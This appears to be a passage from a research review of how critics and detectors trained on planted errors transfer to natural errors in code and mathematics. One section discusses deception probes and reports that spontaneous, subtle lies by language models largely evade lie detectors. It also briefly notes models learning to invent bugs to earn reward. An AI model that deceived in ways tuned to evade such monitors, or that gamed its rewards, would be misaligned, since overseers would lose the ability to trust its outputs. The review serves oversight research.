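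The main limitation of testing a critic on harmless edits is that some traces appear only when an edit makes the answer wrong. The earlier calculation contains a stray 48 because the editor changed a value that the next step depends on. Rewording the same line would not create this mismatch. A critic could therefore accept every harmless edit and still rely heavily on inconsistencies that natural errors don't have.

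### Matching on token probability

Language models write by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a symbol. Suppose that after `if t` in the hot-spell function, the generator gives `>` a probability of 96% and `>=` a probability of 2%. When it samples from these probabilities, it will write `>=` in about one answer in 50, whereas an editor who plants the error writes it every time. A detector that can predict the generator's choices may flag the `>=` just because it is unlikely.

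Natural errors will occur more often than planted ones where the generator gives the wrong token a fairly high probability. To check whether this matters, a team can use the generator to compute the probability of each wrong token in both sets. It can then pair every planted error with a natural one of similar probability and compare how often the critic catches each kind. If the critic catches more planted errors before matching but not after, unlikely tokens probably explain the difference. The team can also choose correct answers that contain equally unlikely tokens, so that a detector can't succeed just by flagging them.

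There is little direct evidence on how much this changes in practice. The single-token explanation for why mutants were easier to catch in *RTLReviewBench* remains a guess. The method needs the generator's probabilities, which companies often don't provide. An error that comes from misreading the request may not have any single wrong token, and an edit can make the tokens after it unlikely as well. An unlikely token can also be a legitimate reason to look more closely at a line, so matching may remove a clue that would also have helped the critic find natural errors.

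### Testing on errors nobody planted

Each of these checks covers a particular trace, and a critic may have learned one that nobody thought of. A test on natural errors can detect reliance on any trace, provided that it also includes correct answers to measure false alarms. If natural errors are scarce, a team can provoke some without editing any text. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a review of tests for factual errors, calls such data semi-natural. One example is PsiloQA, in which models answered questions without the text they needed. The resulting errors contain no traces of editing, but a disproportionate share of them come from missing information.

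Detectors trained on planted errors can pass a test like this. *HalluPeer* (2026) used a Qwen model to insert false statements into peer reviews of scientific papers, then trained detectors on the result. The detectors scored about the same on statements inserted by Mistral and Llama models, so they were probably not relying on traces specific to Qwen, although all three models could leave similar traces. The researchers also checked 1,161 authentic reviews and found false statements in 20. The best detector caught all 20, which a detector that recognized only signs of editing could not have done. But it also flagged 22.1% of the clean reviews (about 250), so only about one in 14 of its flags was correct.

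Research on lie detection faces a very similar problem. Researchers often train lie detectors on the output of models they have instructed to lie. A detector may then learn to recognise the effects of the instruction instead of the lie, just as a detector trained on planted errors may learn to recognise the effects of the edit instead of the error. Many lie detectors are activation probes, small classifiers that take as input the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text.

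Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In half of the experiment the prompt told the model to be honest or to deceive, and in the other half it only gave the model an incentive to deceive:

| Training data | Test data | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 |
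| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 |

The probe trained on instructed deception scores 0.107 lower when tested on spontaneous deception. Most of that drop seems to come from the test being harder, because even a probe trained on spontaneous deception reaches only 0.934. The probe trained on instructed deception scores 0.041 below that.

The gap was much larger when the probes also had to identify the type of deception. Probes trained on instructed data recognised 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, compared with 93% and 77% for probes trained on spontaneous data. The probes trained on instructed data still recognised 99.5% of honest answers, so they mostly failed by classifying deceptive answers as honest. Luikham studied only one model, and another model labelled the spontaneous answers, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

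*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) shows how a combined score can hide such a failure. Its main detectors had AUROCs of 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter one, but more than 90% of the lies in each test came from a model that the researchers had told to deceive. When the researchers compared each lie with a truthful answer to the same scenario, the detectors scored the lie higher 90% to 100% of the time for instructed lies, but only 53% to 72% of the time for spontaneous ones. At the threshold the researchers used in practice, the detectors caught 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's.

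The researchers don't take this as strong evidence that the detectors are broken, because the spontaneous lies were much subtler. Many relied on omission or euphemism, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. Comparing answers to the same scenario controls for the topic but not for how blatant the lie is. The researchers could separate the two explanations by instructing a model to tell equally subtle lies. If the detectors caught those and still missed the spontaneous ones, a trace of the instruction would be the more likely explanation for the difference.

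Training on artificial data doesn't always hurt performance much. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* reports that probes trained on template-based text did nearly as well as probes trained on models' own responses. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) found that monitors could recover most of their performance without the activations from the run in which the behaviour occurred, though using those activations gave a modest and consistent improvement.

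These probes mostly look for deception or other behaviour, whereas critics look for mistakes. A model that lies may still have the correct answer in its activations, but a generator that misreads a request may have no internal sign that anything is wrong. The size of the gap for lie detectors is therefore a poor guide to the gap for critics, so researchers have to measure the latter on the critics' own tasks.

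## Testing transfer in code

If training on planted bugs makes a critic better at finding natural ones, it matters much less whether the two kinds of bug look alike. Code is the easiest place to test this, because failing programs and later fixes provide natural bugs. The most direct evidence comes from a 2022 study of bug detectors by He and colleagues and the 2024 CriticGPT study.

### What a transfer test needs

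A critic's scores on planted and natural bugs don't show how much of its skill transfers, because one set may simply be easier. The test also needs a comparison critic, built from the same model with the same amount of computation but without the planted bugs. Suppose the two critics have these recalls:

| | Planted bugs | Natural bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison critic | 40% | 50% |
| Critic trained on planted bugs | 70% | 62% |

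Training raised the critic's recall by 30 points on planted bugs and by 12 points on natural ones, so only 40% of the gain carried over. In the second row, the trained critic's recall is only 8 points lower on natural bugs than on planted ones, but this small gap overstates the transfer because the natural bugs were easier to begin with. If the comparison critic received less training, some of the 12-point gain might have come from the extra computation.

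The natural bugs must also come from a source other than the critic. If a team collects bugs by running the critic and keeping those that people confirm, it can't use them to learn what the critic misses. An earlier version of the same critic is a poor source too, because the two versions probably overlook similar bugs.

Finally, the test has to count false alarms. A critic can raise its recall just by making more comments, so recall is comparable only between critics with similar false alarm rates.

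### CriticGPT on ChatGPT's own bugs

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on the natural bugs that earlier raters had reported. Contractors who did not know the source of each critique preferred CriticGPT's to a human's in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%, with ties counted as half. The published error ranges are 69% confidence intervals. The usual 95% intervals would be roughly 58% to 67% and 57% to 69%, both still above 50%.

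On planted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The model's lead was smaller on natural bugs, but people had already caught all of these once, so the human critiques were probably better on them than on planted bugs. The smaller lead therefore doesn't prove that transfer was poor.

ChatGPT is hard to compare with CriticGPT because ChatGPT had more fine-tuning, while CriticGPT wrote its critiques using a search procedure. The procedure made CriticGPT quote a passage and comment on it, generated several continuations, kept those that the reward model scored highest, and repeated this until there were 28 critiques to choose from. In the final selection, each quoted passage raised a critique's score, which favoured longer critiques.

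For a fairer test, McAleese and colleagues trained another version of ChatGPT on a subset of its usual data, with settings and a training time closer to CriticGPT's. They even chose the checkpoint that was best at catching planted bugs. CriticGPT without the search still had higher precision and recall on the natural bugs, which human raters, not the critic, had identified. This is the best evidence in the study that skill learned mostly from planted bugs transfers to natural ones.

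### Where CriticGPT's gains shrank

CriticGPT's training helped more on planted bugs than on natural ones. Without the search, CriticGPT caught as many planted bugs as a model lacking this training would have caught with about 30 times as much pre-training computation, by a rough extrapolation. On natural bugs, this version's critiques could be less comprehensive than those of ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues attribute this partly to the difference in computation and partly to CriticGPT's caution, since it made fewer false claims but also missed more bugs.

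They also report that the critic "learns to omit many types of error" that were rarer among the planted bugs. This is unsurprising given the training method. If contractors seldom plant a type of bug they weren't asked for, comments about that type will seldom match the reference bug, and critiques that include them will tend to score lower. The critic then learns to leave such comments out, even when they would be right about a natural bug.

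The search improved results on both planted and natural bugs, so reinforcement learning had probably suppressed some comments that the model could still produce. If recall falls on certain types of natural bug, a team could try asking for longer critiques before retraining the critic, although longer critiques also contain more false claims.

The comparison between the two sets isn't exact, because McAleese and colleagues measured different things on each. They checked whether critiques mentioned the known bug in the planted set, and whether they missed any clear and severe problem in the natural set. A critique could mention the known bug and still miss another severe problem, so part of the difference in results may come from the measures.

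Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, but GPT-4 rather than human raters graded the results. These critics also trained without reference bugs, so a fairer comparison would use a critic trained on natural bugs with written descriptions.

### Answers that people had found hard to judge

Two further experiments tested the critic on errors that people find hard to spot. The first was the review of "flawless" ChatGPT answers. Second raters confirmed a serious problem in 24% of the answers that CriticGPT flagged, compared with 6% in the replication without critiques. Most of these answers weren't code, so they fell outside the critic's main training domain.

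The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, which probably contained more errors than average, so it does not show that the critiques made raters four times as good at finding errors. A better control would show another group of raters the same flagged answers without the critiques. Still, it is encouraging that the critic found real problems in a domain for which it had seen few or no planted errors.

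The second was the experiment with hard programming-contest problems, in which critiques didn't significantly help contractors pick the passing solution. The errors were natural and nobody had selected them for being easy to notice, so this test was in one respect fairer than the main one. But it used an early critic without the search and only one critique per solution. The positive results on code therefore mostly concern natural bugs that people had already found, and the study provides little evidence about harder ones.

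McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the planted bugs differ considerably from the natural ones. That difference is a good reason to distrust CriticGPT's score on planted bugs as an estimate of its performance in use, but the results on natural bugs still show that some skill transferred.

### A detector that lost 56 points of recall

The wrong-variable detector that He and colleagues trained transferred much less well. Its recall fell by 56 percentage points and its precision by 7 when real bugs replaced the planted ones in the test. They built it on CuBERT, a language model pre-trained on code, and each test contained 336 buggy functions and 336 correct ones.

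The small drop in precision is misleading. The correct functions were the same in both tests, so the detector must have raised the same number of false alarms, and the whole drop came from catching fewer bugs. Suppose a detector flags 5% of correct functions and its recall falls from 91% to 35%. If half the functions have bugs, its precision falls only from 95% to 88%. Precision alone can therefore make a large failure of transfer look minor when a test has equal numbers of buggy and correct programs.

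The real bugs had the same form as the planted ones because He and colleagues found them by searching the histories of open-source projects for changes that their planting rules could have produced. The real bugs differed in which variables people confused and in what code. The planting method had ignored these patterns by choosing among the possible bugs at random.

### How rare bugs reduce precision

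When He and colleagues made bugs realistically rare, the detector's precision fell to 3%. The table shows how quickly precision falls with prevalence for a critic that flags 80% of buggy functions and 5% of correct ones:

| Buggy functions | Share of flagged functions that are buggy |
|---|---|
| 1 for every correct function | 94% |
| 1 in 10 | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% |
| 1 for every 2,000 correct functions | 0.8% |

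In the last row, 100 buggy functions come with 200,000 correct ones. The critic catches 80 of the bugs and raises 10,000 false alarms. Catching all 100 bugs would raise its precision only from about 0.8% to about 1%. For half of its flags to be right while it still catches 80 bugs, it could flag only one in every 2,500 correct functions.

The ratio of 1 to 2,000 describes simple bugs in finished open-source code. A generator's first attempts at difficult requests contain errors much more often, and the same critic could be useful there. If 20% of those attempts were faulty, 80% of the critic's flags would be right. A team should therefore measure how common errors are where it plans to use the critic before deciding how many false alarms it can accept.

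### Planting harder bugs with BugLab

One way to improve transfer is to plant better bugs. *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) describes BugLab, which trains two models against each other. A selector chooses a small change to a correct function, such as a different variable, operator or number, and a detector tries to locate and repair it. The selector learns to choose the changes that are hardest for the detector, which then trains on them.

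The detectors took their final test on 2,374 real bugs from Python packages. The table gives the share of cases in which one type of detector, a graph neural network, found both the right location and the right repair. The test on planted bugs also includes some correct functions, which the detector had to recognise as correct:

| Training data | Randomly planted bugs | Real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of randomly planted bugs | 62.4% | 20.0% |
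| New random bugs throughout training | 69.4% | 21.2% |
| Bugs chosen by the selector | 69.6% | 24.2% |
| Selector's bugs, plus harmless rewrites of the code | 70.3% | 26.4% |

Even the best detector did far worse on real bugs than on planted ones. The selector raised the score on real bugs by 3 points but hardly changed the score on planted ones. New random bugs added 7 points on planted bugs but only about 1 on real ones. A team that used the planted test to choose a training method would therefore have seen a large benefit from the random bugs and almost none from the selector.

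The selector's mix of bug types was less realistic than the random mix. Allamanis and colleagues published the share of each type, and the total variation distance from the real bugs, calculated from those shares, is 0.24 for the selector's mix and 0.19 for the random mix. For example, about 24% of the selector's bugs were swapped arguments, compared with 12% of the real ones. Training on the selector's bugs still gave better results, probably because the selector avoided bugs that were detectable without much understanding of the code.

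Training on the harder bugs also made the detector reject more correct code at its normal setting. The detector trained on random bugs accepted as correct 47.5% of the functions whose real bugs developers had fixed, while the one trained on the selector's bugs accepted 32.9%. The second detector was still better overall at ranking buggy code above fixed code.

Some of the planted bugs didn't change what the program did. Python's `find` method returns −1 when it finds nothing and never returns a lower number, so `<= -1` and `== -1` have the same effect. The selector could swap one for the other, and the swap would count as a bug. The detector then reported such differences in real code. Allamanis and colleagues checked 1,000 warnings on popular packages and found only 19 real bugs.

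### Training first on planted bugs, then on real ones

He et al. kept the simple random bugs and added a second phase of training on real bugs to improve transfer. In the first phase, each planted bug comes with the correct version of the same function. The training objective rewards the detector for representing the two versions differently, because it otherwise has trouble distinguishing programs that differ by only one or two tokens.

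In the second phase, the detector for wrong variables trained on 626 real bugs and 118,888 correct functions. The objective in this phase gives less weight to examples that the detector already classifies confidently, so the many easy correct functions don't dominate training. The test functions came from projects that weren't in the detector's training data.

To find out which part of the procedure helped, the researchers also trained detectors with one phase, with both kinds of bug mixed together, and with planted bugs in both phases. Their published precision and recall imply roughly these numbers of bugs caught and false alarms:

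| Training | Wrong variables caught (of 336) | False alarms | Wrong operators caught (of 491) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | 119 | 3,350 | 241 | 2,250 |
| Real bugs only | 0 | 0 | 127 | 139 |
| Both kinds mixed together | 81 | 1,350 | 204 | 1,370 |
| Planted bugs, then planted bugs among many correct functions | 21 | 38 | 29 | 79 |
| Planted bugs, then real bugs among many correct functions | 46 | 25 | 216 | 197 |

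The last two rows give the most informative comparison, because both detectors were trained on realistic numbers of correct functions in the second phase and only the bugs differed. With real bugs in place of planted ones, the detector found roughly twice as many wrong variables and seven times as many wrong operators. Even the detector trained only on planted bugs raised few false alarms after the second phase, so much of the improvement in precision came from the correct functions.

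The planted bugs were still necessary. A detector trained only on real bugs never flagged a wrong variable, and it caught far fewer wrong operators than the two-phase detector. Training on a mix of real and planted bugs didn't work well either, because the planted bugs greatly outnumbered the real ones.

Higher precision also meant catching fewer bugs. For wrong variables, the two-phase detector avoided more than 99% of the false alarms but lost 73 of the 119 catches. Some of this difference reflects how readily each detector flags code. He and colleagues therefore compared average precision, which summarises precision across all possible thresholds, and found it three to four times as high with two phases as with planted bugs alone or with the mixture.

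The gain didn't extend to every type of bug. For swapped function arguments, two-phase training caught only 14 of 246 bugs, with about five false alarms, and had no clear advantage in average precision. He and colleagues attribute this to the distinct character of these bugs but have no more specific explanation.

In further experiments, giving the detector more correct functions in the second phase raised average precision from 7 to 21 for wrong variables and from 20 to 40 for wrong operators. Adding real bugs lowered recall at first. Recall began to recover only when the detector had seen about 16% to 32% of the second-phase data, or roughly 100 to 280 bugs for these two types. A team that adds a few dozen real bugs and sees recall fall therefore shouldn't assume that the approach has failed.

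The starting model mattered too. He et al. added the second phase to a graph neural network trained on BugLab's bugs. Its precision on wrong operators rose from 3% to 52%, while recall fell from 56% to 32%. The network then caught only two of 336 wrong-variable bugs, while the CuBERT detector caught 46, probably because it had already learned a lot about code in pre-training.

### What happened on live code

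The test set has one wrong-variable bug for every 183 correct functions. If the ratio were 1 to 2,000, the two-phase detector's precision would drop from 65% to about 14%. So He and colleagues also ran their detectors on the latest versions of more than 1,000 open-source projects and inspected 100 random warnings for each type of bug.

Fifty of the warnings about wrong variables were bugs, and another ten were lesser problems, mostly unused variables. This is much better than 14%, so such mistakes may occur in live code at a higher rate than 1 to 2,000. For swapped arguments, only 17 warnings were bugs, although precision on the test set was 74%. The 74% came from just 19 flagged functions, too few to be reliable.

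Of 100 warnings about wrong operators, only six pointed to bugs, while 80 were about style, such as comparing a value with Python's `None` using `==` instead of `is`. Developers had made such style changes in the past, and the training data counted them as real bug fixes. After the researchers filtered these warnings out, 37 of another 100 pointed to bugs. Training on natural data can therefore also lead a detector to flag working code, if the labels count changes that fixed nothing as bug fixes.

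### Code critics since 2025

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. CuBERT has 340 million parameters, and each detector looked for one simple type of bug. CriticGPT reviewed short answers without access to other files. Current reviewers can search a whole project and run its code. Trębacz and colleagues found that these abilities helped GPT-5 find more critical problems with fewer false alarms. Training it for code review improved it further.

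These reviewers can find many natural bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) traces human-confirmed bugs back to the pull requests (proposed code changes) that introduced them. Within its first five comments, the best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, named 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before accepting the change and 64.2% of those they found only later. The 15-point difference suggests that a test made only of problems noticed in code review will overestimate recall, as one would expect from how CriticGPT's natural bugs were selected.

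Model-written code may be harder to review. When OpenAI's reviewer commented on code changes written entirely by Codex, the author changed the code in response to 46% of the comments, compared with 53% for changes written by people. The reviewer also found fewer of the known bugs in Codex's code, and its recall there fell faster when it had less computation. An earlier reviewer model had reported those known bugs and people had confirmed them, so the absolute recall is probably too high for both kinds of code. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that a distribution shift may explain the weaker results on Codex's code, but they don't say whether the reviewer was trained on planted bugs.

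*BugScope* (2025) describes a system that gives a language model guidelines drawn from real bug reports and from planted examples, which are altered copies of the real ones. On 33 real bugs from 21 projects, it had a precision of 86% and a recall of 88%. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.87, compared with 0.51 for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. With only 33 bugs, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 95%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the planted examples from that of the bug reports, so either could be responsible for most of the benefit.

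### A collapse with several possible causes

In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) found the largest recent gap in performance between planted and natural bugs. They tested five general-purpose models on 100 planted bugs and 50 pull requests that had fixed real ones. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 score of 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real pull requests. The gap suggests that scores on planted bugs may overstate performance on real ones, but the comparison has serious problems. It also doesn't test transfer, because the models weren't trained on the planted bugs.

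The changes with planted bugs had a median length of 5 lines, while the real pull requests had a median of 117. Judging by the size limits Kumar and colleagues give, every change under 10 lines had a planted bug and every change over 50 lines was a real pull request. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of planting from the effect of length.

The labels are a bigger concern. Kumar and colleagues counted every block of lines that a fix removed or changed as a bug location, but fixes often include unrelated tidying. Their totals imply nearly five labelled locations per pull request. Haiku averaged two comments per pull request, so it could have found only about 40% of the locations even if every comment had been right. And if Kumar and colleagues gave the models the fixes as developers had submitted them, the models had to find bugs in changes that removed bugs.

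Haiku did much better on another set of 50 real pull requests, for which people had written the expected comments, with an F1 score of 0.364. The projects and the judging method were different, but the result suggests that much of the collapse came from how the first test was built. *RTLReviewBench* gives another reason to check labels before believing a large gap. Before the audit of faulty labels, most models seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one generator.

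Labels written by people are incomplete too. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) reports that when people independently reviewed the same 50 pull requests several times, each round found real problems that the previous one had missed. At least three review tools agreed on each of 41 further concerns missing from the list of known problems. If some of those are real, the test wrongly counts them as false alarms. Natural test sets can therefore understate precision for much the same reason as planted ones, so people should check a sample of the supposed false alarms.

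### Evidence from repair

None of these recent studies compares a critic trained on planted bugs with an equally trained critic whose training data had none. The closest results concern models that repair bugs. *BuggyMLE* trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to fix planted bugs in machine-learning code, then tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems reported on GitHub. Training on bugs of every difficulty helped the model solve significantly more of these problems, but training only on easy bugs or only on hard ones made it worse.

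That result only partly agrees with BugLab's. Harder bugs improved BugLab's detector, but training only on hard bugs hurt the Qwen model. The two projects define difficulty differently, and one tests detection while the other tests repair. Even so, a team that selects planted bugs for subtlety, as OpenAI did, would be wise to keep some easier ones.

Simple bugs can also teach skills that work in larger programs. *PreciseCoder* (2026) trained models only on single-line bugs and found that they solved more problems in whole projects, with smaller changes. It also found that rewarding a model only when the final program passes its tests teaches it to invent bugs in correct code. Adding a reward for small edits that verifiably fix the bug reduced the average edit from 7–15 lines to 3. A critic trained only on faulty code could also learn to invent bugs, and measuring its recall on planted bugs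 would not reveal this.

*RXSynth* (2026) cites work by Alrashedy and colleagues in which a smaller set of artificial bugs, chosen for their similarity to real ones, gave better results than a larger unfiltered set. In one of their experiments, pre-training on all the artificial examples reduced performance on the real task.

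## Testing transfer in mathematical reasoning

Several groups have trained or tested models on planted mathematical errors and then tested the same models on natural ones. The results are mixed, partly because a natural error often depends on the reasoning around it.

### A planted slip and a natural misconception

One problem in ProcessBench asks for the whole number *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. The answer is 152. The last column below condenses a wrong solution by Qwen2-7B, which Zheng and colleagues print as an example. The middle column shows how an editor might plant an error in a correct solution and recalculate the later steps:

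| Step | Planted error | Natural error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cosine repeats every 360°. | Cosine repeats every 360°. |
| 2 | 568 − 360 = **218**, so cos 568° = cos 218°. | 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°. |
| 3 | cos θ = cos (360° − θ), so cos 218° = cos 142°. | Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so **cos θ = cos (180° − θ)** and cos 208° = cos (−28°). |
| 4 | *n* = 142 | Cosine is an even function, so cos (−28°) = cos 28° and *n* = 28. |

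No earlier step leads to the 218, and a critic can catch it by repeating one subtraction. The false identity in the natural solution comes from misapplying a true fact, that cosine is symmetric about 180°, which actually gives cos θ = cos (360° − θ). The next step uses the evenness of cosine only because the false identity produced a negative angle.

A critic with the same misconception would find no error in the passage. To catch the error, a critic has to use the correct identity or test the false one on an example. When the model QwQ-32B-Preview reviewed this solution, it tested the false identity on 30° and found that cos 30° and cos 150° have opposite signs.

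Many natural errors are plain slips, but even these depend on context in a way that random slips don't, because they happen where that particular generator tends to go wrong.

### Training models to correct planted slips

This difference mattered in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, in which Wu, Kapur and colleagues trained small models to notice and correct their own mistakes. One task was to multiply four-digit numbers step by step. To work out 1234 × 5678, a model multiplies 1234 by each digit of 5678 and adds up the results. The first addition is 9872 + 86380 = 96252.

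Wu and colleagues planted one to four errors in a fifth of the training solutions. They replaced each chosen step with three lines:

1. a wrong version of the step, such as 9872 + 86380 = 106252
2. the words "Ah! I made a mistake"
3. the correct step

To decide what the wrong versions should look like, they read through the errors of two models that they had trained on correct solutions. They settled on six kinds of slip:

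| Slip | Example in place of 96252 | Share of planted errors in additions |
|---|---|---|
| Carry a digit wrongly | 106252 | 50% |
| Replace two neighbouring digits at random | 91752 | 20% |
| Replace one digit at random | 96752 | 12.5% |
| Change one digit by at most 2 | 96352 | 12.5% |
| Add a random number between −10 and 10 | 96259 | 2.5% |
| Add a random number between −100 and 100 | 96181 | 2.5% |

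In the multiplication steps they left out the carrying errors and doubled the other shares.

Ordinary training makes a model more likely to write every line in its training data, including the wrong ones. Wu and colleagues avoided this by masking the loss on the planted slip, so the slip didn't count towards the training objective. The slip stayed in the model's input, but the model learned to write only the announcement and the correction.

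They also used 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. Checking a sum can be about as hard as doing it, so a model might fail at multiplication simply because it can't check its work. A Sudoku move is much easier to check than to find.

To test the trained models, Wu and colleagues cut a solution off immediately after its first error and let the model continue. The planted errors came from the same procedure as in training. The natural errors came from a version of the model that had trained only on correct solutions. A model recognised an error if its next line announced a mistake:

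| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Models corrected fewer natural errors than planted ones, even where they recognized the natural errors fairly well. Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the planted multiplication errors but only 40% of the natural ones. The training also improved final-answer accuracy only modestly. The gain was less than 5 percentage points on multiplication. On Sudoku, accuracy rose by about 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 but did not improve for gemma-3.

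### Why coverage was not enough

In multiplication, the six slips can reproduce nearly all of the models' natural errors, so missing error types probably don't explain the result. For each of 100 faulty solutions, Wu and colleagues went back to the step with the natural error and drew 10,000 planted errors for that step. At least one matched the natural error exactly in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 99.0% for gemma-3 and 96.0% for Llama-3.2.

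For 70% of Qwen2.5's errors and 30% of gemma-3's, the procedure had a more than 15% chance of producing the same wrong number on each draw, so these matches weren't just luck over thousands of attempts.

So the planted numbers were realistic, but their positions probably weren't, because Wu and colleagues chose the steps at random. After training on correct solutions, Qwen2.5 solved 92% of the problems, and a typical solution has seven steps. If most failures involve a single error, the model gets only about 1% of steps wrong. Roughly 99 of every 100 planted errors therefore landed on steps the model would have done correctly.

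On such a step, a model can find and fix the slip by redoing the calculation. The same method fails on a natural error, because a model inclined to write 106252 for 9872 + 86380 will probably get the same answer again. This would explain why corrections fell so sharply, though Wu and colleagues make the more general claim that the models failed to generalise to errors that depend on context.

The models' repeated mistakes fit this explanation. When Qwen2.5 failed to correct a natural multiplication error, it wrote the same wrong result again a quarter of the time, sometimes immediately after writing that there was a mistake. Making the output more random didn't significantly change how often Qwen2.5 corrected itself, so the wrong result was probably still much more likely than the alternatives. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to calculate a step and to check it without learning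 to use the check to change the calculation.

(They also write that a model which recognises an error without correcting it almost always repeats it. That is hard to square with the other figures. Qwen2.5 recognised but didn't correct about 38 of every 100 natural errors, and a quarter of its 60 failures is only 15.)

Natural errors happen on steps that are hard for the model, while random slips mostly fall on easy ones. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of the error itself, researchers could also plant a *different* wrong number at the step where the model went wrong. If the model missed the planted number too, the difficulty of the step would explain the failure. If it caught the planted number but accepted its own, it would have trouble with that specific mistake.

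Wu and colleagues also tried prompting language models to plant more realistic errors. The models often wrote that they were making a mistake, or made mistakes that looked unnatural. Carefully chosen examples in the prompt might help, but the researchers found that writing such examples began to resemble designing the six slips by hand. Wu and colleagues still think prompting may be the only practical method for more complicated reasoning.

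The results of this experiment may not generalise far. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were toy problems. The researchers measured coverage only for multiplication, so some of the very large drop on Sudoku could be due to unrealistic planted moves. Most importantly, they trained models to correct themselves. A separate critic may be good at the steps where the generator is weak, and could then catch errors by redoing the calculation. A critic built from the same model as the generator has less of this advantage.

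### Who made the error and whose turn it appears in

Self-correction also differs from criticism because the model has to object to text in its own reply, while a critic usually receives the answer in the user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured how much this matters by putting the same error either in the user's message, to which the model wrote a new reply, or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued.

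Tsui used three collections of errors. The simplest contains mistakes such as 1 + 1 = 3, and another contains errors that GPT-4.1 planted in solutions to GSM8K problems. The third consists of genuine model errors from PRM800K. The table gives the average share of cases in which models without special training in long reasoning still reached the right answer:

| Errors | In the user's message | In the model's reply | In the model's reply, followed by "Wait" |
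|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial planted errors | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| 1,313 errors planted by GPT-4.1 | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| 448 genuine model errors | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Models are much less likely to correct an error in their own reply than the same error in the user's message, whether the error is planted or natural. Tsui calls the relative drop in correction rate a blind spot and reports an average of 64.5% across 14 models. If a model corrects 80% of errors in the user's message and 20% in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80 = 75%.

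However, none of these errors came from the model under test. To see how much that matters, one has to keep the error in the user's message and change who made it. Tsui did this with errors that three models had made in ProcessBench and left uncorrected. When shown their own errors in a user's message, the models reached the right answer in only 6.1% to 9.9% of cases. On a different benchmark, with mathematical and factual errors, the range was 4.3% to 10.8%.

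Llama-3.1-8B allows a rough comparison within one model. When the error was in the user's message, it recovered from 65.2% of the errors GPT-4.1 had planted, but from only 12.4% of its own errors on GSM8K and MATH problems. The source of the error therefore seems to matter a great deal. Some of the gap must reflect the difficulty of the problems, though, because a model's own errors come from problems it got wrong, and MATH is harder than GSM8K. A fairer test would plant errors in correct solutions to the problems the model had failed.

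The low figures may even be slightly too high. Tsui regards the recovered errors as ones the model had the knowledge to catch, but a new message also gives the model a second attempt at the problem, and some second attempts succeed by luck. Researchers could measure how often this happens by asking the model to solve each problem again without seeing the faulty solution.

The last column of the table shows that adding "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the blind spot on average. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, models could write that there was a mistake and then repeat it. This difference may arise because a prompt to reconsider mainly helps when the model would have done the step correctly. That was usually the case when someone else had made the error, and by definition less often the case when the model had made it.

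Tsui's design can't fully separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears, because the model also starts a new turn after an error in the user's message. The new turn could matter more than the change of speaker. Researchers could separate the two by putting the error in an earlier reply by the model and having the user ask for a review, so that the model starts a new turn in both conditions.

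Training can reduce the blind spot. Tsui found that the usual collections of example answers contain hardly any words that introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". Solutions by reasoning models often contain them. After training on 5,306 such solutions, Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 36.3% of GPT-4.1's planted errors in its own reply, up from 1.9%. Its recovery rate for errors in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, so the blind spot shrank partly because the model got worse at correcting those errors. Tsui didn't report whether the training also helped the model correct errors it had made itself.

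Reasoning models show little or no blind spot, so the 64.5% shouldn't be applied to most current systems. A critic that receives answers from users also avoids most of the position problem. It still has to find mistakes it might have made itself, and the planted errors in this benchmark don't test whether it can.

### Do planted and natural errors rank models alike?

A test with planted errors could still help a team choose a critic if it ranked critics in the same order as a test with natural errors. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* by having GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to contain particular kinds of error, such as a contradiction, a missing condition or a theorem that doesn't apply. Volunteers checked a tenth of the 6,216 test cases and judged more than 92% of the changes correct.

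Nine of the models in this test also appear in Zheng and colleagues' results for ProcessBench. The two benchmarks use different scoring formulas, so only the order of the models is comparable:

| Model | Planted errors (PRMBench) | Natural errors, MATH problems | Natural errors, all of ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 68.8 | 88.9 | 87.9 |
| GPT-4o | 66.8 | 63.6 | 61.9 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 53.6 | 42.1 |
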